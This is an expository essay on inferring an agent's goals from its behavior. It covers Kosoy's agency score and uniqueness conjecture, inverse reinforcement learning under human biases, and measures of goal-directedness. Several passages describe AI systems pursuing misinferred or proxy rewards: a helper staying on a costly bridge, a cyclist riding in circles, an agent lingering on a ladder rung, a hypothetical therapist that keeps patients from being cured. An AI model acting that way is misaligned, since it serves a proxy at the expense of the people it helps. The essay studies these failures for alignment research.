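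A policy that mixes over all the best actions determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions best. That is enough to find the best policy in the same environment, and so are data from nearly every other source studied. The exception is error-free comparisons, in which a person always picks the better of two courses of events. These reveal only the order of the options, which isn't enough to determine which gamble is better. If people instead err in the Boltzmann way with β = 1, the error rate also reveals the size of the gap, because they choose correctly 73% of the time when the better option is worth 1 more and 88% of the time when it is worth 2 more.

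A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. In the greenhouse, heating with the original boiler gives a warm reading nine times in ten and a cold reading otherwise. A reward of 1 for a warm reading after heating therefore averages 0.9, as does a reward of 9 for a cold one. With the weaker boiler, these rewards average 0.55 and 4.05. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average in the new environment. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state.

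Kosoy's method has an advantage here because AIXI's prior includes every computable environment, and a whole policy specifies what the agent would do after any evidence, including evidence that its boiler is weak. One policy therefore describes behavior in many environments, so it could plausibly determine the agent's goal almost completely.

### The uniqueness conjecture

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposed a precise version of that hope. Suppose the prior is known, and one policy is the ideal AIXI policy for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂. The conjecture says that U₁ and U₂ are *locally equivalent*. This means that for every endless history there is some finite beginning of it, and numbers α > 0 and β, such that

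U₁ = αU₂ + β

for every history that shares this beginning. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a single deadline works for all histories. After that many steps, whatever has happened, the two functions differ only by rescaling.

The equivalence has to be local because an early incentive can be too small to change any decision. If U₂ is U₁ plus a bonus of 0.01 for turning left at the first junction, a car that always turns left may be ideal for both. After the first turn the bonus is fixed, so the functions differ only by a constant.

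A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the conjecture should allow for more than rescaling, since squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 leaves its maximum in the same place. Kosoy answered that squaring changes the expected utility of gambles, which can reverse a choice. This matters because an agent that is uncertain about its environment is always choosing between gambles.

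The same commenter found a more serious problem. In Go, changing the value of some bizarre position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect the winning strategy if good play never reaches it. Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture false as stated. Suppose the ideal policy never takes a certain action, and U₂ equals U₁ except that everything after this action is worth 0. Since no utility is below 0, the change doesn't make the action more attractive, and the policy is still ideal. If U₁ varies after the action, no rescaling can match it to U₂, which is constant there.

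Kosoy suggested four repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations, not on actions.
- Use only rewards that depend on what the agent's future actions could lead to.
- Compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can produce.
- Require the policy to be ideal even after actions it wouldn't take.

A second counterexample shows that the first repair fails. An agent can heat or idle, and each observation is "warm" or "cold". Let k be the number of warm readings before the first cold one. The two utility functions are U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, and both equal 1 if the readings stay warm forever. Suppose the prior assigns probability ¾ to an environment that starts warm and in which heating always brings a warm reading and idling always brings a cold one.

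After n warm readings, heating is worth at least 1 − (5/8) × 2⁻ⁿ on U₁, because the agent keeps the utility it has already gained even if it is wrong about the environment. Idling is worth at most 1 − (6/8) × 2⁻ⁿ, even if every other environment then delivers warmth forever. By the same reasoning, heating is also better on U₂, where it is worth at least 1 − (1/2) × 3⁻ⁿ and idling at most 1 − (3/4) × 3⁻ⁿ. So always heating is ideal for both functions. But near the endless warm history, α would have to equal (3/2)ⁿ for every large n, which is impossible for a constant.

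The controller in this example never faces a choice that depends on how much a fourth warm hour is worth compared with a third. It is also barely an agent by Kosoy's measure, since "always heat" takes only a few bits to write down. The conjecture was meant for policies with an infinite score. The commenter suspected it fails for those too, but couldn't construct an example. Kosoy has since marked the conjecture as false, but still hopes that other versions are true.

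This assumes that the observer knows the agent's prior. Otherwise, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can explain the same behavior. One agent might see a 10% chance that lighting the boiler causes an explosion and rate the harm at 10, while another sees a 1% chance and rates the harm at 100. Both expect a harm of 1 from lighting it, so both refuse to do so for a benefit of ½. Kosoy concludes that the observer should aim to recover only the product of probability and utility.

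The product is enough for a helper who starts from the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a safe boiler always passes inspection and a dangerous one passes one time in ten. If the boiler passes, this helper expects a harm of about 0.1 whichever explanation is right, and lights it. A helper who uses an independent estimate of 1% would light it under the first explanation and refuse under the second. Kosoy's criterion for an aligned AI describes the first kind of helper, an AI that pursues the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs, improved by any further evidence the AI has.

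### Doing better at an unnamed goal

Kosoy ultimately wants a helper that pursues the agent's goal better than the agent does, even if no one can say what that goal is. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this *superimitation*, where the helper is the imitator and the agent is the original. PreDCA is now called Physicalist Superimitation.

An observer can expect to recover an agent's utility function more or less perfectly only as the agent's score goes to infinity, and in that limit the agent is already optimal and needs no help. At any finite score, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skillfully than the agent does.

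The imitator therefore needs some advantage over the original. Kosoy considers giving it more actions and observations, but then it might produce the observations of a happy person without making the person happy. Letting it act alongside the original while seeing everything the original sees has a similar flaw, and nobody knows how to arrange it. Kosoy prefers to give the imitator more computing power. In the puzzle machine example from the section on computation, even the version that solved only one puzzle in a thousand had a high net score. That is strong evidence that the machine is for solving puzzles, and a faster machine could solve the rest.

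The advantage also makes previously harmless ambiguities matter. Kosoy doubts that the third repair, comparing utility functions only on histories the original can produce, would be enough for superimitation. The imitator improves on the original by doing things the original doesn't do, and utility functions that agree on the original's histories may differ there.

### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies how badly things can turn out after the small, easy mistake of treating a means as an end. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables has made this mistake. In the paper's model, the inferred reward is a blend of the true reward r and the value function V, with weights 1 − β and β. V is high in states where good things are likely to follow, including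 states that are unpleasant in themselves.

Their example fits the courier's loop with different rewards. The depot pays nothing, and a courier that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε each hour. An hour on the bridge costs 1, and an hour at the market pays a large amount M, after which the courier returns to the depot. The courier may stay at the depot or on the bridge as long as it likes. The goal is the highest average reward per hour. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the bridge has a value about 997 higher than the depot's, because the market comes next. A blend with β = 1% gives these averages:

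| Policy | True reward per hour | Blended reward per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Stay on the bridge forever | −1 | 8.98 |

In this example, an AI that optimizes the blend stays on the bridge, the worst thing it could do, whenever β is above about 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed share of V, however small, once M is large enough and ε small enough. They trace the danger to environments where the best states are hard to revisit and some poor states that lead to them are easy to stay in.

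Potential shaping also rewards the courier for reaching the bridge, but it cancels that reward when the courier leaves and penalizes it for lingering. The blend rewards the courier again for every hour it stays. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment with the same flaw as the blend, in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles indefinitely.

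The error can come from a common way of training AI systems, in which people compare short clips of behavior and an algorithm infers the reward. The algorithm assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If they also consider the situation at the end of the clip, the algorithm learns V itself, up to a constant, from one-step clips, and a mixture of the reward and V from longer ones. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent trained on a learned reward for the game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top rung. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Since cured patients leave, the therapist might never help them resist for longer.

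Kosoy's score would rule out the blend if the courier could park on the bridge but didn't, because parking is a simple policy that does far better on the blended reward. But if traffic never lets the courier stop there, moving on is the best policy for both the true reward and the blend, so the courier's behavior can't distinguish them. A helper that inferred the blend and was able to stop would then stay on the bridge, where the true reward penalizes it every hour.

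## How should human irrationality be treated?

A helper can mistake a person's errors for goals, just as it can mistake means for ends. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer can predict this person's behavior very well by assuming that they want cigarettes, but a helper that relied on this assumption would keep buying them cigarettes.

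Researchers have treated human irrationality in three main ways: as random noise around good choices, as the product of specific biases such as impatience, or as the best a planner with limited resources can manage. Kosoy's measure takes the third approach. It identifies a goal that the person pursues far better than random policies would, even if imperfectly.

### Errors as random noise

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that their errors are random and cancel out as observations accumulate. The smoker's errors are all in the same direction, so more data only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

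*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. Most people would recognize the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. An observer who models human error only as random noise can't tell this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

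The noise model also does not account for how hard a good option is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when it can easily find both. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, though not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. Each star has the same value in both mazes, so a Boltzmann model predicts the same choice in both.

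In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a very wrong estimate of that person's reward. For any task with continuous actions, any model of the person and any record of behavior, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. The observer's estimate of this person's reward is still off by more than half the largest possible squared error. But the construction raises the probability of precisely the recorded actions and barely changes the others, which no natural bias would do.

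They also prove a bound on the error in the inferred reward when the person's choices meet a condition, roughly that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. (Formally, the logarithm of each choice probability must be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters.) The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average divergence between the person's behavior and the model of it, so a more accurate model guarantees a tighter bound.

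To test this on people, Hong and colleagues had ten volunteers play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position from their play. As the researchers shifted the observer's model of the player from near-perfect play toward how the volunteers actually played, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the pad's position. Hong and colleagues also assumed that ideal data would identify the reward uniquely, which is often false.

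Another option is to let the amount of noise vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. Some earlier methods chose one Boltzmann constant β for a whole type of question, so where a bias was likely, they gave less weight to every judgment, including unbiased ones. The 2026 paper chooses β based on the particular answers being compared. A β near zero discards a biased judgment, but it doesn't recover the judgment the person would have made without the bias.

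### Errors as specific biases

Evans and colleagues modeled two kinds of irrationality, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by, for example, 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. But on the 30th day they prefer the $100, because $110 a day later is then worth only $55 to them.

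Unlike a naive discounter, a sophisticated one foresees this reversal. In the paper's example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' theorem.

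In one test, an agent eats at the donut shop twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. A model without discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, though with a margin of error of 7 points they may have been evenly split. Two other experiments support the approach better. When 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, they rated temptation highest. Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the agent's tastes, wrote their own explanations. The three most common types were also the three the model found most probable, although people mentioned false beliefs more often than temptation.

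All three experiments compare the model's inferences with people's guesses, since a fictional diner has no true preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find another standard.

A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beside a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

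An observer who assumes the wrong bias may infer the wrong preferences. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who attributed the student's missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helper might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

They tried learning the bias from data instead. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids: an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisier version of each. The biased ones were a naive and a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. A neural network then learned how each demonstrator turned rewards into moves. They measured success as the share of the available true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward.

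| Observer's assumption | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. For the optimal demonstrator, the network that started from nothing was best at predicting moves in new grids (72%, against 64% for the network that started from an optimal planner), but it learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

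Shah and colleagues were pessimistic about learned planners because they are inexact. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, and the learned planners recovered about 87%. But the exact algorithm averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, because it assumed that the demonstrator planned almost perfectly, and it recovered under 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators. An exact planner is better only when its model of how the demonstrator plans is roughly right. The experiment also assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way on every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption about people.

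### Errors as limited agency

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have argued that many apparent errors are sensible ways to save effort. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) summarizes their approach, resource-rational analysis, which includes mental effort in the agent's utility function. The agent chooses a decision rule by weighing its expected results against the effort it takes, so a rule of thumb can be the best choice. A model in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to attention, subtracting utility for each bit of information the agent gathers about its situation.

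Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, gives a mathematical version, developed in close collaboration with Daniel Braun. Ortega was struck that spiders build webs and ants find food with resources that look hopelessly inadequate by the standards of classical rationality. The theory starts with an agent's default distribution over options, P₀, and charges the agent for moving to a different distribution P. The agent maximizes

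(expected utility under P) − α · D(P‖P₀),

where D is the relative entropy, the information needed to move from P₀ to P, and α is the price of information. The best P gives each option a probability proportional to P₀ · exp(U/α). This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, so the noise model is also a model of limited resources, provided that information is the only resource that matters.

Kosoy's agency score fits into the same theory. The score treats an agent as a quantilizer, which draws a policy from the best fraction q of the baseline. The relative entropy of that choice is log₂(1/q) bits, which equals the agency score when q has its best-fitting value. For the toy car with nine lefts in ten turns, the score of 6.54 bits is the information needed to move from coin tossing to a random choice among the lists with at least nine lefts. Those lists average 9.09 lefts, while an agent that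 used the same 6.54 bits as efficiently as possible would average about 9.35.

Neither theory accounts for how hard an option is to find, and that difficulty misled the agent in the maze. Several experiments account for it by modeling how people search for a plan.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that examines a limited number of states, follows the most promising partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out. In one of the paper's games, an agent must collect keys and open doors to reach one of three gems. In one run, the agent needs two more keys to reach the blue gem, but it spends its only key on a door that brings it a little closer and gets stuck. The observer still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. The paper notes that children as young as 18 months offer help to adults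 whose plans have failed.

Eight people guessed the agent's goal at several points in each of ten runs, six of which involved detours or failures. The limited-planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their guesses, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann noise, even though that method had access to the complete runs in advance. Three quarters of the way through runs by five human players, the limited-planning model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks. The samples were small, and the model had only three possible goals to choose from in one game and five in the other.

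Jacob and colleagues infer each agent's planning budget along with its goals. In simulated mazes, their method predicted 44% of an agent's moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. That comparison favors their method, because the simulated agents planned exactly as it assumes. On real games of chess between people, it predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.77% for a method that varies how much players trust their first instinct. The inferred budgets are more impressive than this small gain in accuracy, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time allowed for the game.

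Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let planning depth vary from moment to moment. They trained several policies on one shared reward, each counting rewards over a different number of steps, and then trained a component that mixes these policies according to the situation. They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. In scenarios kept out of training, the method's first guess matched the pedestrians' actions 64.7% of the time and the drivers' actions 71.8% of the time, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Measures based on the inferred depth correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness.

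Kim and colleagues inferred a reward consistent with the standard method's, so their better predictions seem to come from a better account of planning, though part of the gain may come from the flexibility of a mixture of policies. Other researchers now treat planning limits as the main object of study. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people attend to. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers the parameters of a person's limited planning, and claims that reward learning alone generally can't recover them.

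Nobody appears to have published an application of Kosoy's measure to human data. The experiments above support the general idea that people are capable planners with limited resources, but each one specifies a search procedure and either a short list of goals or a simple form of reward in advance. Kosoy's measure specifies neither, and an observer would need to know a person's whole policy to calculate it.

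### A slip or a preference?

We can use the toy car to see, without human data, which errors the measure would classify as errors. Suppose one car goes left at every junction except the sixth, and another goes right at every third junction. As before, random policies are uniform draws from the 1,024 lists of turns, and "the share of left turns" takes 3 bits to describe.

| Behavior | Explanation | Agency score | Length of utility function | Net score |
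|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right turn | Wants left, slipped once | 6.54 | 3 | 3.54 |
| One right turn | Wants left, except at junction six | 10 | 6.32 | 3.68 |
| Right on every third turn | Wants left, slipped three times | 2.54 | 3 | −0.46 |
| Right on every third turn | Wants exactly this pattern | 10 | 5 | 5 |

For the single right turn, the two explanations are almost tied. Specifying one junction in ten takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which nearly cancels the 3.46 bits that the exception adds to the agency score. The table includes no bits for indicating that there is an exception. Adding one bit for this would put the slip ahead, and adding the 8 bits that the toy language used earlier for this list would leave the preference with a net gain of only 2 bits.

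If the utility function for the regular pattern takes 5 bits, however, the observer considers a preference for the pattern about 44 times as likely as error, and the gap grows with the length of the trip. After 1,000 junctions, the pattern has an agency score of 1,000 bits, while wanting to go left has about 86. Patternless mistakes never get this far ahead. With this baseline, the observer therefore treats random slips as mistakes but systematic biases as values, even though systematic biases are the errors a helper most needs to recognize.

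Kosoy's simplicity baseline removes this advantage. A regular pattern is easy both to describe and to produce, so including a bias in the goal lengthens the goal's description about as much as it raises the score. The observer then has no reason to prefer either explanation, unless the bias saves computation.

The puzzle machine from the section on computing power shows how that could work. It tries all 2⁵⁰ possible answers to a 50-bit puzzle each morning, and its net score is 60 bits when each doubling of preparation time adds one bit. Suppose the machine leaves every third puzzle blank, and a goal that includes leaving those puzzles blank takes 5 more bits to describe.

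| Every third puzzle | Net score, wants to solve them all | Net score, wants to leave every third blank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits long | 60 | 55 |
| 50 bits long, like the rest | 59.4 | 60 |

If every third puzzle is 100 bits long, the machine that needs the fewest bits to solve as many puzzles also leaves the long ones blank. Adding a preference for blanks makes the goal 5 bits longer without improving the explanation, so the observer concludes that the machine was trying to solve the long puzzles and couldn't. If all the puzzles are equally hard and the goal is to solve them all, a machine could do as well by trying two thirds of the possible answers, which saves 0.6 bits. If the goal includes the preference for blanks, a machine needs about 5 extra bits to identify which puzzles to skip. The two explanations are then nearly tied.

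The observer can therefore recognize a bias as an error if avoiding it would have taken more computation. This applies to the maze, and perhaps to the student who found it easier to guess than to plan. It probably doesn't apply to the person who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since comparing the two sums takes no effort. An observer using a score that accounts for computation might well conclude that this person values today's money more.

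### Do people have a utility function?

Some people doubt that humans have a goal to infer. In a 2026 online discussion of agency, a commenter argued that people are loose bundles of evolved and learned rules of thumb, and that a utility function describing a person's behavior would be at least about as complex as the person's genome, which is three billion letters, or about six billion bits. The commenter added that no utility function would fit some of this behavior, because people lack clear preferences between some options and would accept some series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

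The complexity objection is weaker against Kosoy's method than it looks, because the utility function doesn't have to account for habits and mistakes, which may make up most of the six billion bits. The objection would be serious if people's values themselves were that complex. The observer would then tend to settle on a simpler goal that roughly fits, and a powerful helper would pursue that goal.

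Kosoy's main defense is that the objection undermines the question it is meant to answer. Calling an AI aligned, good or safe assumes that people have values the AI could serve or violate, and asking which AI to build already treats people as agents who choose according to their values. Kosoy compares treating people as agents to using the sun's center of mass, which astronomers do successfully even though it has no exact definition, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

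This is a good answer to someone who says that people have no values, but it doesn't establish that a person's values form a single utility function. Someone can care about honesty and kindness without being able to say how much of one is worth how much of the other, and a helper could still betray those values.

In an early exchange with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, Kosoy compared people with internal conflicts to a committee. If no change of plan could help one member without hurting another, the committee's joint policy maximizes some weighted average of the members' utilities, and an observer could infer roughly that average. Christiano replied that real committees rarely reach such an efficient compromise, and that assuming efficiency avoids the difficulty.

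A simple case supports Christiano. Suppose that exercising lowers a person's utility by 6 today and raises it by 10 tomorrow, and that the person counts everything after today at half its value. Exercising today is then worth −6 + 5 = −1, so the person skips it, and does the same every day. But on each day of a month, the person would judge exercising every day that month to be better than never exercising. On the first day, for example, the whole month is worth −6 + ½ × (29 × 4 + 10) = 57. No weighted average of these daily selves' utilities makes skipping the best policy, so the committee argument doesn't apply.

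Kosoy hopes that such selves might still behave as one agent through superrationality, the idea that people in the same position should expect each other to choose alike. Each daily self would then exercise, expecting the others to do the same. Some people manage this, but the ones who most need help don't.

Kosoy replied to Christiano that inference can recover the values people would act on after long thought. In Kosoy's example, a sick person thinks there is a 90% chance that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine, then sees a controlled trial that favors conventional medicine. Without time to think, the person doesn't connect the trial with the choice and takes the homeopathic pill. With time to think, the person realizes that the trial settles the matter and takes the conventional one. An observer who knows both responses can infer that the person wants the pill that works,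 even if the hasty choice is much more common. The observer needs to know the person's whole policy, including what they would do with more time. Reflection also has to correct the error, and some people who skip exercise would still skip it after thinking it over.

Preferences can also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes a film service whose user tries many genres before settling on thrillers. In the simplest setting, where the user faces the same choice repeatedly, an observer who always guesses that the user's latest choice is the best one has a total loss at most 1 greater than the user's own loss while learning. That guarantee assumes that the user liked thrillers best all along, but the same viewing record would fit someone whose taste moved from comedies to thrillers.

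Kosoy has outlined an AI protocol that would infer the user's goals only from the user as they were before the AI began to influence them. The AI would then gain nothing by changing what the user wants. A policy covers every possible history, so the earlier user's policy also includes how they would have changed with age, experience or persuasion. The score doesn't distinguish which of those changes the user would have welcomed.

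## How do other measures of goal-directedness compare?

Nobody can compute Kosoy's score exactly for a realistic agent, so other researchers have built measures that are less general but can be calculated. Two of these formalize Dennett's intentional stance by scoring a system on how well a goal predicts its behavior, whereas Kosoy's score measures how few policies achieve the goal as well as the system does.

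### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device is a rule that gives probabilities for the next output, based on what has happened so far. An agent has a goal, and the observer predicts its outputs by working out what would serve that goal. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case because the descriptions "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go is just as reactive, but describing it as trying to win is far shorter than listing its weights.

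The observer starts with a collection of devices and a collection of goals, each with a prior weight. Let M_d be the weighted average probability that the devices give to the observed behavior, and M_g the same for agents pursuing the goals. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

Pr[agent | behavior] = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Calculating M_g requires a model of error. Orseau and colleagues use an "ε-greedy" agent, which takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and any other action otherwise. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If there are two actions and exactly one is best at each step, the probability of a particular record with m best actions in T steps is

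1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of T. For the toy car with nine lefts in ten turns and the goal of turning left, this is 1/110, compared with 1/1,024 for coin tossing.

A device can explain the car's turns equally well. Suppose the devices are cars that turn left with some fixed probability, and all probabilities are equally likely in advance. The chance of this list of turns is again 1/110. Here, the hypothesis that the car wants to go left makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that it usually goes left, so the observer gives even odds to "agent" and "device".

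Goals and habits are easier to tell apart in the paper's experiments. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons, and each balloon is a possible goal. Each device chooses a move based on the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability under each kind of explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

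| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changes its target partway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favors "agent" by about 940 to 1, and the slow path is also classified as an agent's. The fifth row uses a model in which goals can change. With a fixed goal, the agent figure is 92.1 and the device explanation is favored. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, although no device predicts it well, so a low probability of agency doesn't mean that the observer has found a mechanism that explains the path.

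Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that covers all computable devices and goals, weighted by simplicity. In this version, describing an agent as a device never takes many extra bits, because a short program that plans for a goal is itself a device. Kosoy faced the same problem. Orseau and colleagues address it by penalizing devices for running time. Agents' planning isn't penalized this way, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal to prevent this.

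### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with chance instead of with devices. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. In a Markov decision process these are the policies of maximum-entropy IRL, one for each value of β. The measure, called MEG, is the accuracy of the best one:

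MEG(π) = max over β of the expected sum, over all decisions, of [log π_β(action) − log(1/k)],

where k is the number of available actions and the expectation covers the situations that π gets into.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model also gives this an 80% probability, and its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit. For the car with nine lefts, MEG is 5.31 bits, the same as for the Boltzmann fit described earlier.

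MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG meets three conditions:

- Replacing U with aU + b changes nothing, for any a other than zero.
- MEG is zero for a uniformly random policy and reaches its maximum for a policy that is uniquely optimal. With ten left-or-right decisions, the maximum is 10 bits.
- MEG is zero for any utility function that the decisions can't affect.

Kosoy's score also stays the same under positive rescaling of the utility function and is zero for goals the agent can't influence. The usual formula for maximum-entropy IRL, with β fixed at 1, does change under rescaling, so doubling the utility of cheese makes the mouse look more goal-directed.

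When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score in a chosen class of utility functions. The observer limits which variables a goal can depend on, but MEG doesn't penalize complexity. If goals can depend only on the number of left turns, the irregular list with five lefts scores 2.02 bits, because 252 of the 1,024 lists have five lefts. If goals can depend on the exact list, every deterministic car scores the full 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the system's own actions out of those variables, and mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

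They also prove that if a system can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high on those variables as on the target. An observer therefore doesn't have to look far ahead to detect goal-directedness, but a high score on a variable also doesn't show that the agent values that variable for its own sake.

MEG was tested in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent toward a cliff. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal square, -10 for falling off the cliff, and -1 for every other square. Each policy got one MEG score for the true reward function and another for the best reward function that a small neural network could find.

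| Policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The true reward's score falls from 37.8 to 2.4 when a tenth of the choices become random. This is probably because, under the Boltzmann model, an agent that cares enough to follow the best route would almost never step toward a cliff. The learned reward can adapt to those steps, so its score falls more slowly. The network's search gives only a lower bound on MEG, which is why the learned reward can score below the true one in the first row.

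A second test widened the goal from one square to four. The score on the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because the task became easier, but the score on the learned reward stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares explains the policy better than the true reward does. Kosoy's score could also wrongly favor the narrower goal, unless describing that goal takes more bits than the goal adds to the agency score.

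| | Agents and devices | MEG | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | a goal's predictions with a mechanism's | a goal's predictions with chance | the policy's performance with random policies' |
| Possible goals | a given list, or in theory all computable ones | a chosen class | all computable ones |
| Guard against contrived goals | prior weights | choice of variables | penalty for length |
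| Computable | for short lists in small worlds | in small worlds | no |

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider Kosoy's measure hard to use because it takes a maximum over all utility functions and machines. They propose a simpler measure, the probability of getting the policy by drawing a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of drawing the policy uniformly at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this ratio on 10,000 small environments, half with optimal policies and half with random ones. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in one state forever, which optimal policies did less often.

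### Always doing the worst thing

Suppose the car turns right ten times and the observer tests the hypothesis that it wants to turn left.

| Measure | Ten lefts | Ten rights |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's agency score | 10 bits | 0 |
| MEG | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| ε-greedy agent, gain over coin tossing | 6.54 bits | 6.54 bits |

MEG gives both cars the maximum score because β can be negative, and a car that avoids left turns is as predictable as one that seeks them. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a result is to have happened by accident. They add that one could multiply MEG by −1 for policies that do worse than random.

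The sign matters more when the goal is unknown. Since a can be −1 in the first condition, U and −U always have the same MEG, so an observer who looks only for the highest score can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that avoids it. Mindermann and Armstrong found the same ambiguity between a planner and its reverse. The observer can resolve it by assuming that β is positive, which is a normative assumption much like Kosoy's.

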